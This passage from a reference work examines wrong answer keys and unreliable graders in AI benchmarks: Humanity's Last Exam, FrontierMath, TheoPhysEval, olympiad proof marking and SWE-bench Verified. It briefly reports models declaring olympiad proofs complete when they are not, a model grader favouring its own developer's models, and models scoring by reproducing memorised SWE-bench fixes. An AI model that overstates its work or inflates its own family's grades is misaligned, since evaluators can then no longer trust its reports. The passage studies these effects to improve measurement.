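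A careful reader can settle this question by consulting the standard. If FutureHouse is right, the answer key is plainly wrong, and a model that relies on a misleading slide scores better than one that reads the standard. A reviewer with five minutes would have seen a confidently written rationale with an official-looking citation and could easily have approved the answer.

### How many answers are wrong

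FutureHouse reported that peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted the answers to 29 ± 3.7% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions. According to Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, the audit covered 321 questions and used both FutureHouse's own literature-search agent and independent specialists. The literature supported about half of the answers, and about a fifth were classed as "nuanced", meaning that the verdict depended on interpretation. The 3.7-point margin is a 95% confidence interval, which accounts for chance but not for mistakes by the auditors.

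The organisers responded with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions and found a disagreement rate of about 18%. If they counted a question as disputed whenever a single expert dissented, the rate rose to 25%, close to the lower end of FutureHouse's range. The questions and answers were the same under both counts, so the increase came entirely from the rule for combining the experts' opinions.

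An invented example shows how much the rule matters. Suppose 15 of 100 questions have wrong answer keys, and three experts independently read every question. Each expert objects to a wrong key 80% of the time and mistakenly objects to a right key 5% of the time.

| Rule for flagging a question | Flagged | Right keys among them |
|---|---|---|
| At least one expert objects | 27 | 12 |
| At least two object | 14 | 1 |
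| All three object | 8 | 0 |

The reported error rate ranges from 8% to 27%, although the true rate is 15%. Requiring two objections comes closest to the true rate here, but only because every expert is fairly good at spotting a wrong key. If the decisive evidence were in an obscure paper that one expert in three had read, requiring two objections would leave most of the wrong keys marked as correct.

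*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* defends the use of several reviewers by noting that sometimes one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that the others had missed and that was essential for confirming the answer. This is a good reason not to trust a lone objector, but also not to outvote one, since the objector may be the person who has read the old paper. Reviewers need to see each other's evidence, and the organisers' procedure does at least provide for that. It also gives the contributor a right of reply. The contributor may know the topic best, but has already committed to the answer and may have won money for it.

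The organisers also argue that some questions draw on contributors' hands-on laboratory experience, which outside reviewers can't easily find in published work. That may well explain some of FutureHouse's "nuanced" cases, but it explains fewer of the contradicted ones, where published work points to a different answer. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the same paper's claim that every question has an "unambiguous and easily verifiable" solution. If only the contributor has seen the evidence, a mark of "correct" means that the model agrees with the contributor.

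They also point out that some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible option, while outside reviewers looked for proof of an answer independent of the other options. FutureHouse disputed one question that asks what adult snakeflies have been recorded eating. The keyed answer is nectar, but FutureHouse could find no record of snakeflies drinking it. Several of the other options are plants or insects from New Zealand, where nobody has found a snakefly, so a test-taker can rule them out. Nectar may still be the best available choice, but a model that picks it may have done so by elimination, without knowing what snakeflies eat.

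FutureHouse's 29% measures conflict with the literature, which can itself be wrong, and the organisers' 18% measures disagreement among experts, so neither is strictly an error rate. Both figures are still far too high for a test whose top scores people compare to within a point or two. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong or misleading* reports that FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks. That set probably favours questions that can be answered by searching the literature, which is what FutureHouse's own agents do.

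### Repairing the exam

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese technology company Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 questions. They confirmed 668 as they stood, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Outside specialists first judged each question, answer and rationale. Several language models also attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts weighed all the evidence. For questions that looked repairable, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections, models suggested others, and the in-house experts chose the final version.

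More than 27% of the exam may be sound, because Zhai and colleagues confirmed a question only when they had positive evidence for it. They attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science. Many of the uncertain questions come from other fields, such as the humanities, and may have correct keys. Some of the revised questions had the right answer but a faulty rationale, which doesn't affect scores.

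The most useful evidence is how the same models scored on each version of the exam. The "changed questions" below are those whose wording or answer key the team altered, and all scores cover text-only questions.

| Model | All, original | All, repaired | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.42 | 48.2 | 18.99 | 48.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.95 | 46.8 | 20.03 | 50.16 |
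| GPT-5.2 | 33.35 | 43.3 | 14.44 | 52.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.00 | 38.8 | 14.20 | 48.16 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.00 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.48 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.90 | 36.4 | 7.87 | 47.45 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.94 | 29.0 | 8.25 | 43.07 |

Every model gained between 8 and 12 points overall, and none overtook another. This suggests that the faults in HLE distort models' scores more than their ranking.

The table can also be used to estimate how many questions the repairs affected. If scores on unchanged questions stayed the same, the share of questions changed equals the overall gain divided by the gain on changed questions. For GPT-5.2 that is 9.95 / 38.04, or 26%, and the figure is nearly the same for most of the other models. So Zhai and colleagues altered the wording or key of roughly a quarter of the text-only questions, well above the organisers' 15.4%. Some of those changes corrected only notation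 or formatting, so the share of wrong keys is lower.

The biology and medicine questions allow a rough check of FutureHouse's figure. Zhai and colleagues judged the keys invalid for 38.2% of the questions in this category that they had not confirmed at the first stage. If unconfirmed questions are as common there as in the whole exam (73%), about 28% of all biology and medicine keys are invalid. The two figures are very close, though the sets of questions behind them only partly overlap.

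The models scored higher on the repaired questions than on the rest. GPT-5.2's scores imply that it matched the key on about 40% of the unchanged questions and 52% of the changed ones after repair. For Grok 4.1 the figures are about 24% and 43%. The filter would produce this pattern, because a fairly easy question could get into the exam only if its key or wording was faulty. The repairs would also produce it if the experts had favoured models' answers. The unchanged questions also include the uncertain ones, some of which probably still have wrong keys that lower scores.

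Models influenced the repairs. When strong models consistently missed a question, the team could send it back to experts, and one of the prompts gave a repair model the earlier models' answers. Human experts made the final decisions, and Zhai and colleagues state that agreement among models doesn't prove an answer correct. Still, an expert who has seen several models give the same answer to an obscure question may find it hard to ignore. If the expert accepts that answer and it is wrong, the error would raise the scores of all similar models, including ones that had no part in the repairs.

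This bias is unlikely to account for most of the gain. If, on one in ten of the changed questions, the experts had wrongly adopted an answer that every model gives, scores on those questions would be ten points too high and overall scores about 2.6 points too high. GPT-5.2 would still have gained more than seven points. The bias could explain its whole gain on the changed questions only if the experts had been misled on more than a third of them. New specialists could test for the bias directly by repairing a sample of the questions without seeing any model's answer, then comparing their answer key with the existing one.

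Alibaba also has a commercial interest, since it develops Qwen3-Max, one of the models in the table, but there is no sign that this affected the results. Qwen3-Max gained 8.2 points overall, slightly less than the average of 9.0, and stayed in the lower half of the ranking. Carelessness is a bigger concern than favouritism. The paper gives the number of models as eight, but its main table has seven. Several gains differ between the table and the text, and Qwen3-Max and Claude Opus 4.5 have identical scores in both columns for the original exam. The overall rise is too large and consistent to result from such slips, but differences of a point or less mean little.

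Some of the corrections are easy to verify. In one mathematics question, working through small cases was enough to show that the formula in the answer key was wrong. Other corrections are judgement calls. One question is about speculative decoding, in which a small "draft" model proposes text and a larger model accepts or rejects it. It asks what share of proposals the larger model should accept if the two models are identical. The original key was "less than 1", because the two roles use slightly different computations on the chip, which introduces rounding errors. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, the theoretical value. An engineer who has measured a share just below 1 in practice might prefer the original answer.

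Repairs also change how overconfident models look. Models taking HLE are prompted to give a confidence level with each answer, and the organisers reported large gaps between confidence and accuracy as a finding about the models. Some of that gap comes from the exam, because a model that gives a true answer with high confidence looks overconfident when the key is wrong. For GPT-5.2, the measured gap fell from 63 to 28 on the changed questions but only from 45 to 36 on the full exam, so much of the overconfidence is probably real.

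### Current versions and scores

The organisers finalised the official set of 2,500 questions in April 2025, three months before FutureHouse published its audit. They announced a separate, regularly updated version for later corrections, HLE-Rolling, which has launched according to Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam* article. A score reported only as "HLE" therefore usually refers to the April 2025 set, including any errors the bug reports missed.

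The highest scores in Wikipedia's copy of Scale AI's leaderboard, dated 1 May 2026, are 46.44% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 44.32% for GPT-5.4 Pro. Newer models have since overtaken both on other tests. When the exam came out, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%, but those scores are a poor baseline because the questions were chosen partly because these models got them wrong, so their scores were bound to be close to zero.

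Wrong keys limit scores here, as they do on MMLU. If 15.4% of the keys are wrong, a model that scores 46.44% without matching any wrong key got about 55% of the correctly keyed questions right. If 26% are wrong, the figure is about 63%. A model that gave only true answers would score between about 74% and 85%.

On 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests and ranks AI models, replaced HLE in its main index with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions split evenly between reasoning and knowledge. Its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, now lists the original HLE among its legacy evaluations. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, because the choice of questions could change a model's score even if its answers stayed the same.

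## Mathematics: checked answers, marked proofs and machine-verified proofs

Mathematics should be the easiest subject to grade, because a true answer doesn't go out of date and anyone with enough skill can work it out again from the question alone. Benchmark makers compare a model's final answer with a stored one, ask experts to mark a written proof, or have a program check a proof written in a formal language. The same work can pass one of these checks and fail another.

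### FrontierMath's answer checker

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, released in November 2024. A specialist typically needs several hours to solve one problem, and several days for the hardest. By early 2026 the collection had 350 problems, with 300 in Tiers 1–3, which run from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and 50 research-level problems in Tier 4. Epoch AI keeps all but twelve of the problems private.

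In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a model can reason at length and run Python code before it answers. It submits its answer as a Python function called answer(), which takes no input and must finish within 30 seconds. The grader runs the function and compares the output with the stored answer. A match earns one point, and a wrong answer or no answer earns nothing.

This leaves very little to judgement. In *FrontierMath*, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) call the problems "guessproof" because the answers are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects that a model should have less than a 1% chance of guessing. A match is therefore strong evidence that the model did some real mathematics to reach the stored answer, but much weaker evidence that its reasoning was sound.

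A model can get a correct answer from a false rule. If points are placed on a circle and every pair is joined with a straight line, the lines divide the inside of the circle into at most 1, 2, 4 and 8 regions for one, two, three and four points. A model that assumes the number always doubles will correctly answer 16 for five points, but for six it will answer 32, and the true maximum is 31. If the test includes only the five-point question, the model gets full credit. FrontierMath's large answers make such coincidences rare, but a model can still pass by finding a true pattern that it can't prove.

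The grader or the question can also be at fault. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three faults that the group fixed in January 2026. In one Tier 4 problem the grader was wrong, and regrading the saved answers gave credit to GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2. Epoch AI also corrected a misstated problem and reran it on every model that had scored over 10% on Tier 4. Only GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at its "high" setting solved it. Tier 4 then had 48 private problems, each worth about two percentage points, so the two repairs could have raised those models' scores by about four points. The third fault was in a public problem whose wording didn't match the question its author meant to ask. Several models had correctly answered the question as written.

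### The June 2026 revision

Such faults turned out to be common. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues reported that second reviewers had checked a random sample and found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed that most of the flags were valid, but waited for a thorough human review before publishing corrected scores. It released version 2 on 12 June.

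| | Problems in version 1 | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors | Problems in version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% | 43 |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% | 338 |

A third of 350 is about 117, and the final count was 147, so about 30 more problems turned out to need attention after the May notice.

Chance can hardly explain the difference between 5% and 42%. If 42% of problems are faulty, a random sample of 20 would contain at most one faulty problem only about once in 3,500 tries. Unless the problems that Epoch AI added later were much worse, the second reviewers missed most of the errors. This is plausible because, when a problem takes days to solve, a reviewer will probably read the author's solution instead of working from scratch, and small errors are easy to miss that way. A model that can solve the problem independently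 provides a second answer to compare with the key, but this check was hardly available in 2024, when no model that Besiroglu and colleagues tested could solve even 2% of the problems.

According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), scores on version 2 are higher across the board and the ranking of models is similar. Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. On version 1, Gemini 3 Pro had scored 38% and 19%. Those are two different models, so the gap reflects progress in AI as well as the corrections. (Gemini 3 Pro's 19% also counts three of the 48 problems as wrong because the connection to the model kept failing.)

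As on MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam, the faulty problems capped scores. If every true answer to a faulty problem was marked wrong, the cap on Tiers 1–3 was about 57%, and Gemini 3 Pro's score of 38% meant it had solved about two-thirds of the sound problems. The stable ranking is consistent with the results from the repaired version of Humanity's Last Exam, since the strong models mostly all lose the same point on a faulty problem.

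OpenAI funded FrontierMath. Epoch AI explains in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems. OpenAI has the questions and solutions, except for a set of 50 problems for which it gets only the questions. Many of the contributing mathematicians didn't know about the arrangement. Epoch AI first disclosed OpenAI's involvement around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model, but didn't explain then who owned the problems or could see them.

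A developer with the solutions could train on them, deliberately or not, and the grader would give memorised answers full credit. The 50 withheld solutions make it possible to test for this. Outside review is also harder because Epoch AI needs OpenAI's written permission to show the commissioned problems to anyone else. Outside specialists audited Humanity's Last Exam within months of its release because its questions were public. They had no such opportunity with FrontierMath, which may be one reason so many errors lasted until 2026.

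### Physics problems that corrected their authors

Experts can also get their own recent calculations wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. Many contributors adapted a problem from one of their own papers, for instance by moving it from a five-dimensional spacetime to a four-dimensional one, so nobody can look up the new answer.

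Physicists usually write such answers as formulas, and the same formula can take many equivalent forms. Chandra and colleagues supplied values for the quantities in each problem so that the answer became a number. This avoided using a model to judge whether two formulas were the same, which they feared would add its errors to the results. One contributor had asked for the rate at which axions, a hypothetical kind of particle, turn into photons inside a solid. The graded version gives the axion's speed, two possible masses and several properties of the material, and requires the two rates.

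Numerical answers are easy to compare, but they depend on conventions. After the final runs, an automated analysis found two questions that did not fully specify their conventions, and Chandra and colleagues extended the answer key to accept the ones the agents had used. This is fair to those agents, but a future model that chooses a different, equally valid convention could still be marked wrong.

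With web search and coding tools, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 answers right, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. Claude Opus 5.5 got 46, Gemini 3.8 Flash 34, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 27 and GLM 5.3 21. GPT-6 Astra's score was lower at first because several more of its answers differed from the key. When the contributors rechecked their solutions, they found subtle errors, and GPT-6 Astra had been right in each of these cases.

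These corrections are more convincing than many of those to Humanity's Last Exam, because a physicist can check a calculation line by line and find the error. But, as with the disputed MMLU keys, the search began with answers that didn't match, so it would have missed any mistake that GPT-6 Astra and a contributor shared. Some contributors had used AI tools on their own solutions, which makes shared mistakes a little more likely. Each agent also had only one run. If the 50 problems are treated as a random sample, 49 correct answers are compatible with a true success rate from about 89% to nearly 100%.

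GPT-6 Astra missed only one problem, which every other agent also missed. The problem gives a curve and asks for a differential equation that would produce it. It was hard to turn into a numerical question, and the solution depends partly on a play on the prompt's wording. Chandra and colleagues kept it because researchers face imprecise problems like this, but missing it is weak evidence of a gap in the model's physics.

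*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports errors in 30 of the 50 expert-written questions in CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory.

### How experts mark a proof

Many mathematical problems have no final answer to compare. They ask for a proof, and somebody has to read it.

Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, tested 11 models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the country's best high school students. They began within hours of the problems' release, so the first models tested could not have seen the solutions. Each model tried each problem four times. Four judges marked the solutions, with two working independently on each. All four had been on a national olympiad team or had reached the last stage of selection for one.

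The competition publishes no official marking scheme, so the judges wrote one for each problem, based on solutions from an online forum that they had checked. Each problem is worth seven points. The first concerns the digits of nᵏ in base 2n, where n is odd. For example, if n is 5 and k is 2, nᵏ is 25, and its digits in base 10 are 2 and 5. The task is to prove that for any k and any d, all the digits are greater than d once n is large enough.

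| Step in the proof | Points |
|---|---|
| Write each digit as a formula, using division with rounding down and a remainder | 1 |
| Swap the order of the rounding and the remainder, which gives a form that is easy to bound | 3 |
| Show that the digit in position i, counting from 0 on the right, is at least n/2ⁱ rounded down | 2 |
| Choose a large enough n, having shown that nᵏ has at most k digits | 1 |

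The last position is k − 1, so every digit is at least n/2ᵏ⁻¹ rounded down. Every digit is therefore greater than d whenever n is at least 2ᵏ⁻¹(d + 1), which completes the proof.

A solution that concluded the claim was true after testing a hundred values of n and finding large digits each time would be right but earn almost no points. A nearly complete proof can lose the last point by not showing that nᵏ has at most k digits, which follows in one line from nᵏ < (2n)ᵏ. Judges could also award points for valid approaches not covered by the scheme.

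The best model in Petrov and colleagues' comparison, a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42. Seven of the 11 models averaged 2 points or less. Nearly all the solutions ended with a claim that the problem was solved, and a common fault was generalising from a pattern in small cases without proof. The same approach often earns credit on tests that check only final answers. Frontier models have since become very good at olympiad problems, but researchers still mark proofs in much the same way.

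Mathematicians now assess AI proofs at research level too. In the First Proof challenge, they set AI models unpublished research problems and mark the proofs. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best model got "six or seven" of the ten problems in the second batch right, whereas a program matching answers to a key would have returned a single number.

### How far experts agree

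Proof marking is of little use if two experts give the same proof very different marks. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested how closely two experts agreed on 48 solutions to the same six olympiad problems. They inserted errors into correct proofs, each meant to lose particular points under the marking scheme, and the experts marked the results from 0 to 7.

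The experts gave exactly the same mark 58% of the time. They were within one point of each other on 85% of the solutions and within two points on 94%, and the average difference was 0.62 points. Ospanov and colleagues summarise this with a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily than small ones:

weighted κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / 49

Here Oᵢⱼ is how often one expert gave i points and the other gave j, and Eᵢⱼ is how often that would happen by chance. Scores of 3 and 4 add a penalty of 1/49, while scores of 0 and 7 add a penalty of 1. Ordinary kappa would be less suitable because it treats both disagreements as equally bad. The experts' weighted kappa was 0.76.

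So a mark on a single proof is reliable to within about a point. The percentages are rough because they come from 48 solutions to six problems, and the experts were marking planted errors, which may be easier or harder to mark than the errors models make themselves. Agreement seems to be higher when graders only decide between right and wrong. Ospanov and colleagues cite about 90% for competitions that mark this way.

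Two experts can still miss the same gap in a proof. But when one of them sees a gap, they can point to the line where it occurs, and the other can fill the gap or concede. Proof-marking procedures use this by making graders resolve their differences. For *QEDBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of university-level proofs, two experts marked each problem where possible and a third settled disagreements. They had instructions to judge whether the argument was sound, and to give full credit to a complete proof even if it looked nothing like the reference solution. A grader who only compared proofs with the reference would fail correct proofs that took a very different approach.

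### Language models as proof graders

Experts are slow and expensive, so researchers have tried using language models to mark proofs. Petrov and colleagues gave three models the marking scheme, a verified solution and an example of a marked answer. The table shows the average marks, out of 42, that the human judges and two of the model graders gave to six of the 11 models.

| Model that wrote the proofs | Human judges | o4-mini | o3-mini |
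|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 12.0 | 18.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 13.8 | 19.6 |
| o3 | 9.1 | 13.2 | 20.4 |
| Claude 3.7 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 19.0 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 12.8 | 19.3 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 7.1 | 23.8 |

With o3-mini as the grader, QwQ ranked first of the 11 models and DeepSeek-R1 ninth, although the human judges gave DeepSeek-R1 ten times as many points as QwQ. o4-mini's scores were much closer to the human judges' scores but favored models from OpenAI, the company that made it. On average, it gave OpenAI's four models about 8.5 points more than the human judges did, and the other seven about 2.8 points more.

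Presentation may explain part of this apparent favouritism. Petrov and colleagues found the proofs from o3-mini and o1-pro unusually clear and well organised, and a grader that struggles to follow the mathematics may give credit for tidy writing. *QEDBENCH* tested for self-preference more carefully by comparing proofs that human experts had rated equally good. The largest advantage for a grader's own model family was far smaller than the general inflation of grades.

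Later model graders are better, though how good they look depends on the measure. *ProofAutoGrader*, the model grader in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), marked 840 proofs that experts had already marked. Its average marks for the 14 models that wrote the proofs had a correlation with the experts' averages of 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. But averaging over many proofs cancels out many individual mistakes, and a grader that added two points to the experts' mark on every proof would still have a perfect correlation. The paper recommends keeping human checks wherever the mark on a particular proof matters.

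Ospanov and colleagues measured agreement proof by proof, which is a harder test. Given a reference solution and the marking scheme, all 14 models compared on this measure had a weighted kappa below 0.70, against 0.76 for the two experts. With neither, no model scored above 0.53, probably because the grader then had to solve the problem itself before marking an attempt. On average, Gemini 3 Pro gave about one and a half points too many, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave a little under one point too few. These models are no longer the strongest available, so current ones may well do better.

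Changing the grading procedure can help as much as changing the model. Ospanov and colleagues tried one method in which the model writes a defence of each possible mark from 0 to 7, then repeatedly judges which defence is fairest. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's weighted kappa from 0.46 to 0.63, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash stayed at 0.66. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that for pass-or-fail grading, the best cheap open-weight graders agreed with the human verdicts as well as frontier models did, at 1–10% of the cost. Requiring several cheap graders to be unanimous let fewer bad proofs through, while a majority vote rejected fewer good ones.

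An imperfect grader can still be good enough for choosing among proofs. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, used their grader to pick the best of 16 attempts at each problem. The proofs it picked averaged 4.14 points out of 7, compared with 2.48 for those picked by a crude grader that only marked proofs right or wrong and 4.62 for those picked using human marks. A grader used this way has to put proofs in roughly the right order, but one used to report that a model scored 60% also has to give accurate marks.

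### Proofs that a program checks

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. A proof in Lean sets out every step, and the checker accepts a step only if it follows from axioms, definitions or already proved results. Nobody can skip a step by calling it "trivial", as Petrov and colleagues found o3-mini often did. If the checker accepts a proof, the theorem is true as stated, no matter who wrote the proof or how hard it is to read.

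This makes it possible to build a benchmark with no answer key. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) sets AI models 68 problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős that nobody had solved as of August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, picked them from 652 open ones as the most interesting and difficult. A model solves one by proving or disproving it in Lean.

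Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports results for five models, each given one attempt per problem with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, disproving problem 74 with a counterexample and proving problem 126. The other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, solved none. Epoch AI acknowledges that Lean surely has some bugs, but expects false passes to be exceedingly rare. It also uses a checker designed to withstand attempts to cheat.

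The checker can't tell whether the formal statement is the one that the mathematicians meant. A well-known Erdős question, which an OpenAI model settled in May 2026, shows how easily the two could differ. The question is how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n:

for every ε > 0 there is an N such that, for all n > N, the number of pairs is at most n¹⁺ᵋ

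The OpenAI model disproved this, and a later project turned the disproof into Lean, so a program has checked it in full. Now suppose that whoever wrote the formal version had put two phrases in the wrong order:

there is an N such that, for every ε > 0 and all n > N, the number of pairs is at most n¹⁺ᵋ

The same N must now work for every ε, however small, so for large n no more than n pairs could be one unit apart. A triangular grid refutes this, because each point inside it has six neighbours one unit away, which makes about three pairs per point. Lean would correctly accept that refutation, and a benchmark would credit the model with settling a famous conjecture when it had only solved an easy exercise.

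A mistake in the other direction could make a problem impossible, or much harder than Erdős intended. It would be difficult to notice because every model would run out of budget, as on a really hard problem.

Somebody who knows the mathematics therefore has to read the formal statements, which is much less work than reading proofs. Of the 68 statements in FrontierMath Erdős, 50 came from a public collection of formal conjectures that Google maintains. AI wrote the other 18 at Epoch AI's direction. Those 18 are fairly simple and passed Epoch AI's first review, but its staff are not Lean experts. When they announced the benchmark in September, they were still looking for specialists to do further checks.

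Lean's strictness also makes a failure hard to interpret. The OpenAI model's disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language, while the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines. The written proof could cite a deep theorem in a sentence, but Lean's library didn't contain that theorem yet, so the formal version had to build it from first principles. A model could find a correct proof of an Erdős problem, spend the rest of its $300 trying to formalise it, and score zero. In terms of the two error rates from the start of this reference, a Lean benchmark with correct statements has a false-pass rate close to zero, but its sensitivity could be well below one.

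GPT-6 Astra's score of 3% is therefore best taken as a minimum. It solved three more of the 68 problems in further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, which Epoch AI keeps separate from the benchmark score. Computing for all the attempts, which produced five solutions in total, cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run.

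## SWE-bench: software tests as the answer key

Programmers check their code with tests, which are short programs that run the code and compare what it does with what it should do. SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, grades AI models with such tests. As with math answers checked by a program, a model can use any method to get the result.

The tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Each task starts from an issue (a user's report of a bug or missing feature) that a developer has since resolved. The model gets the text of the issue and the project's repository (its full set of files) as it stood before the fix. It then edits the files to produce a set of changes called a patch.

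The developer who originally resolved the issue submitted a pull request, a proposed change to the project, containing the fix and new tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes two groups of tests used for grading. "Fail-to-pass" tests fail on the old code and pass once the fix is in place. "Pass-to-pass" tests pass both before and after the fix, so they show whether the model's patch has broken something else. The patch has to pass both groups of tests, which the model isn't shown.

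The fail-to-pass tests are therefore the answer key. Two patches with no lines in common can both pass them, which is a great advantage over comparing text. But developers wrote these tests to confirm one particular fix and had no reason to check whether a different fix would also pass.

### Good patches that fail and bad patches that pass

A task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, has tests that are too narrow. Pylint can also draw diagrams of a program's structure, and a user filed an issue because the diagrams ignored type hints, the optional notes in Python code that state what kind of value a variable holds. If the code declared that "a" was a string, the user wanted the diagram to show "a : String". The developer who fixed this wrote a new function called get_annotation, which the tests import by name even though the issue never mentions it. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified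 no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, many valid patches therefore fail with an import error before the tests check any diagrams.

One task in SWE-Bench Pro, a later benchmark built in the same way, has tests that are too loose. The task is to change NodeBB, a program for running online forums, so that people can register with only an invitation token and no email address. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit posted on LessWrong, found that both tests still supply an email address when they register a user. A patch that still requires one could therefore pass without completing the task.

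Some tests check for fixes the task doesn't mention, and others require incorrect behavior. One task from SymPy, a mathematics library, describes a single bug, but the original pull request fixed three, and the tests check all of them. In a task from the project flipt, the developers had programmed "is not one of" to behave exactly like "is one of" and corrected it only later. The benchmark uses the tests from before the correction, so a model fails if it implements the operator correctly.

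Narrow tests lower the grader's sensitivity, and loose tests raise its false-pass rate. Narrow tests are harder to prove faulty than loose ones. A single wrong patch that passes proves a test is loose, but a patch that fails may be wrong, so someone has to read it to tell whether the test is at fault.

### The making of SWE-bench Verified

By 2024 OpenAI suspected that SWE-bench was underestimating models. One test required a warning to use the exact wording developers had agreed on in a discussion the model couldn't see. OpenAI worked with the benchmark's makers and 93 software developers to screen 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers independently rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and on how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. If any of them gave a 2 or 3, OpenAI discarded the task.

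This strict rule flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. Screening for these and other major problems removed 68.3% of the sample. OpenAI chose 500 of the remaining tasks for a new benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one. Part of the rise came from a shift towards easier tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the screening had removed impossible ones.

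The screening was much less thorough about loose tests. Developers had a rating scale for tests that reject good patches, but only a free-text comment for reporting tests that were easy to satisfy.

### Why OpenAI stopped reporting it

SWE-bench Verified scores became a standard part of model announcements. By February 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI examined whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. It had at least six experienced engineers independently review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. Another team checked every flaw they reported.

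The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of those, the tests enforced details of one implementation. In 26, they checked for features that the description didn't mention, and the other seven had miscellaneous faults. Since OpenAI selected tasks that a strong model kept failing, the 59.4% is weak evidence about the other 362. But the 82 faulty tasks alone make up 16.4% of the benchmark, more than the 5–10% error rate that Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page gives as an earlier estimate. If no model could pass any of the 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the record at the time.

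The 2024 screening was strict but still missed many faulty tests. The developers who did it were not necessarily experts in the projects they reviewed, and to notice that a test was too narrow, they had to imagine a good patch that nobody had written yet. By 2026, reviewers had plenty of failed patches to examine.

OpenAI's other reason for dropping the benchmark was contamination, meaning that the test material was in a model's training data. The issues and their fixes are public, and many companies train on public code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a new parameter called edit_only, which the issue doesn't specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that the project had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

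OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, with up to 15 turns to vary its approach. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. In several of the published examples, the model was given a hint or the opening words of its reply. The examples show that all three models had been trained on some of the material, but not how many points this contamination added to their scores.

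Faulty tests and contamination are separate problems that need different remedies. Better tests would let correct patches pass, but a model could still reproduce a fix it had memorised. New, private tasks would prevent that, though their tests could be just as bad. The two problems also interact on SWE-bench Verified, because a model that has memorised the original fix can reproduce the function names that narrow tests require. Memorisation therefore raises its score most on the faulty tasks, much as memorising MMLU's wrong answer keys raises a model's score on the questions they belong to.

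### The size of both errors

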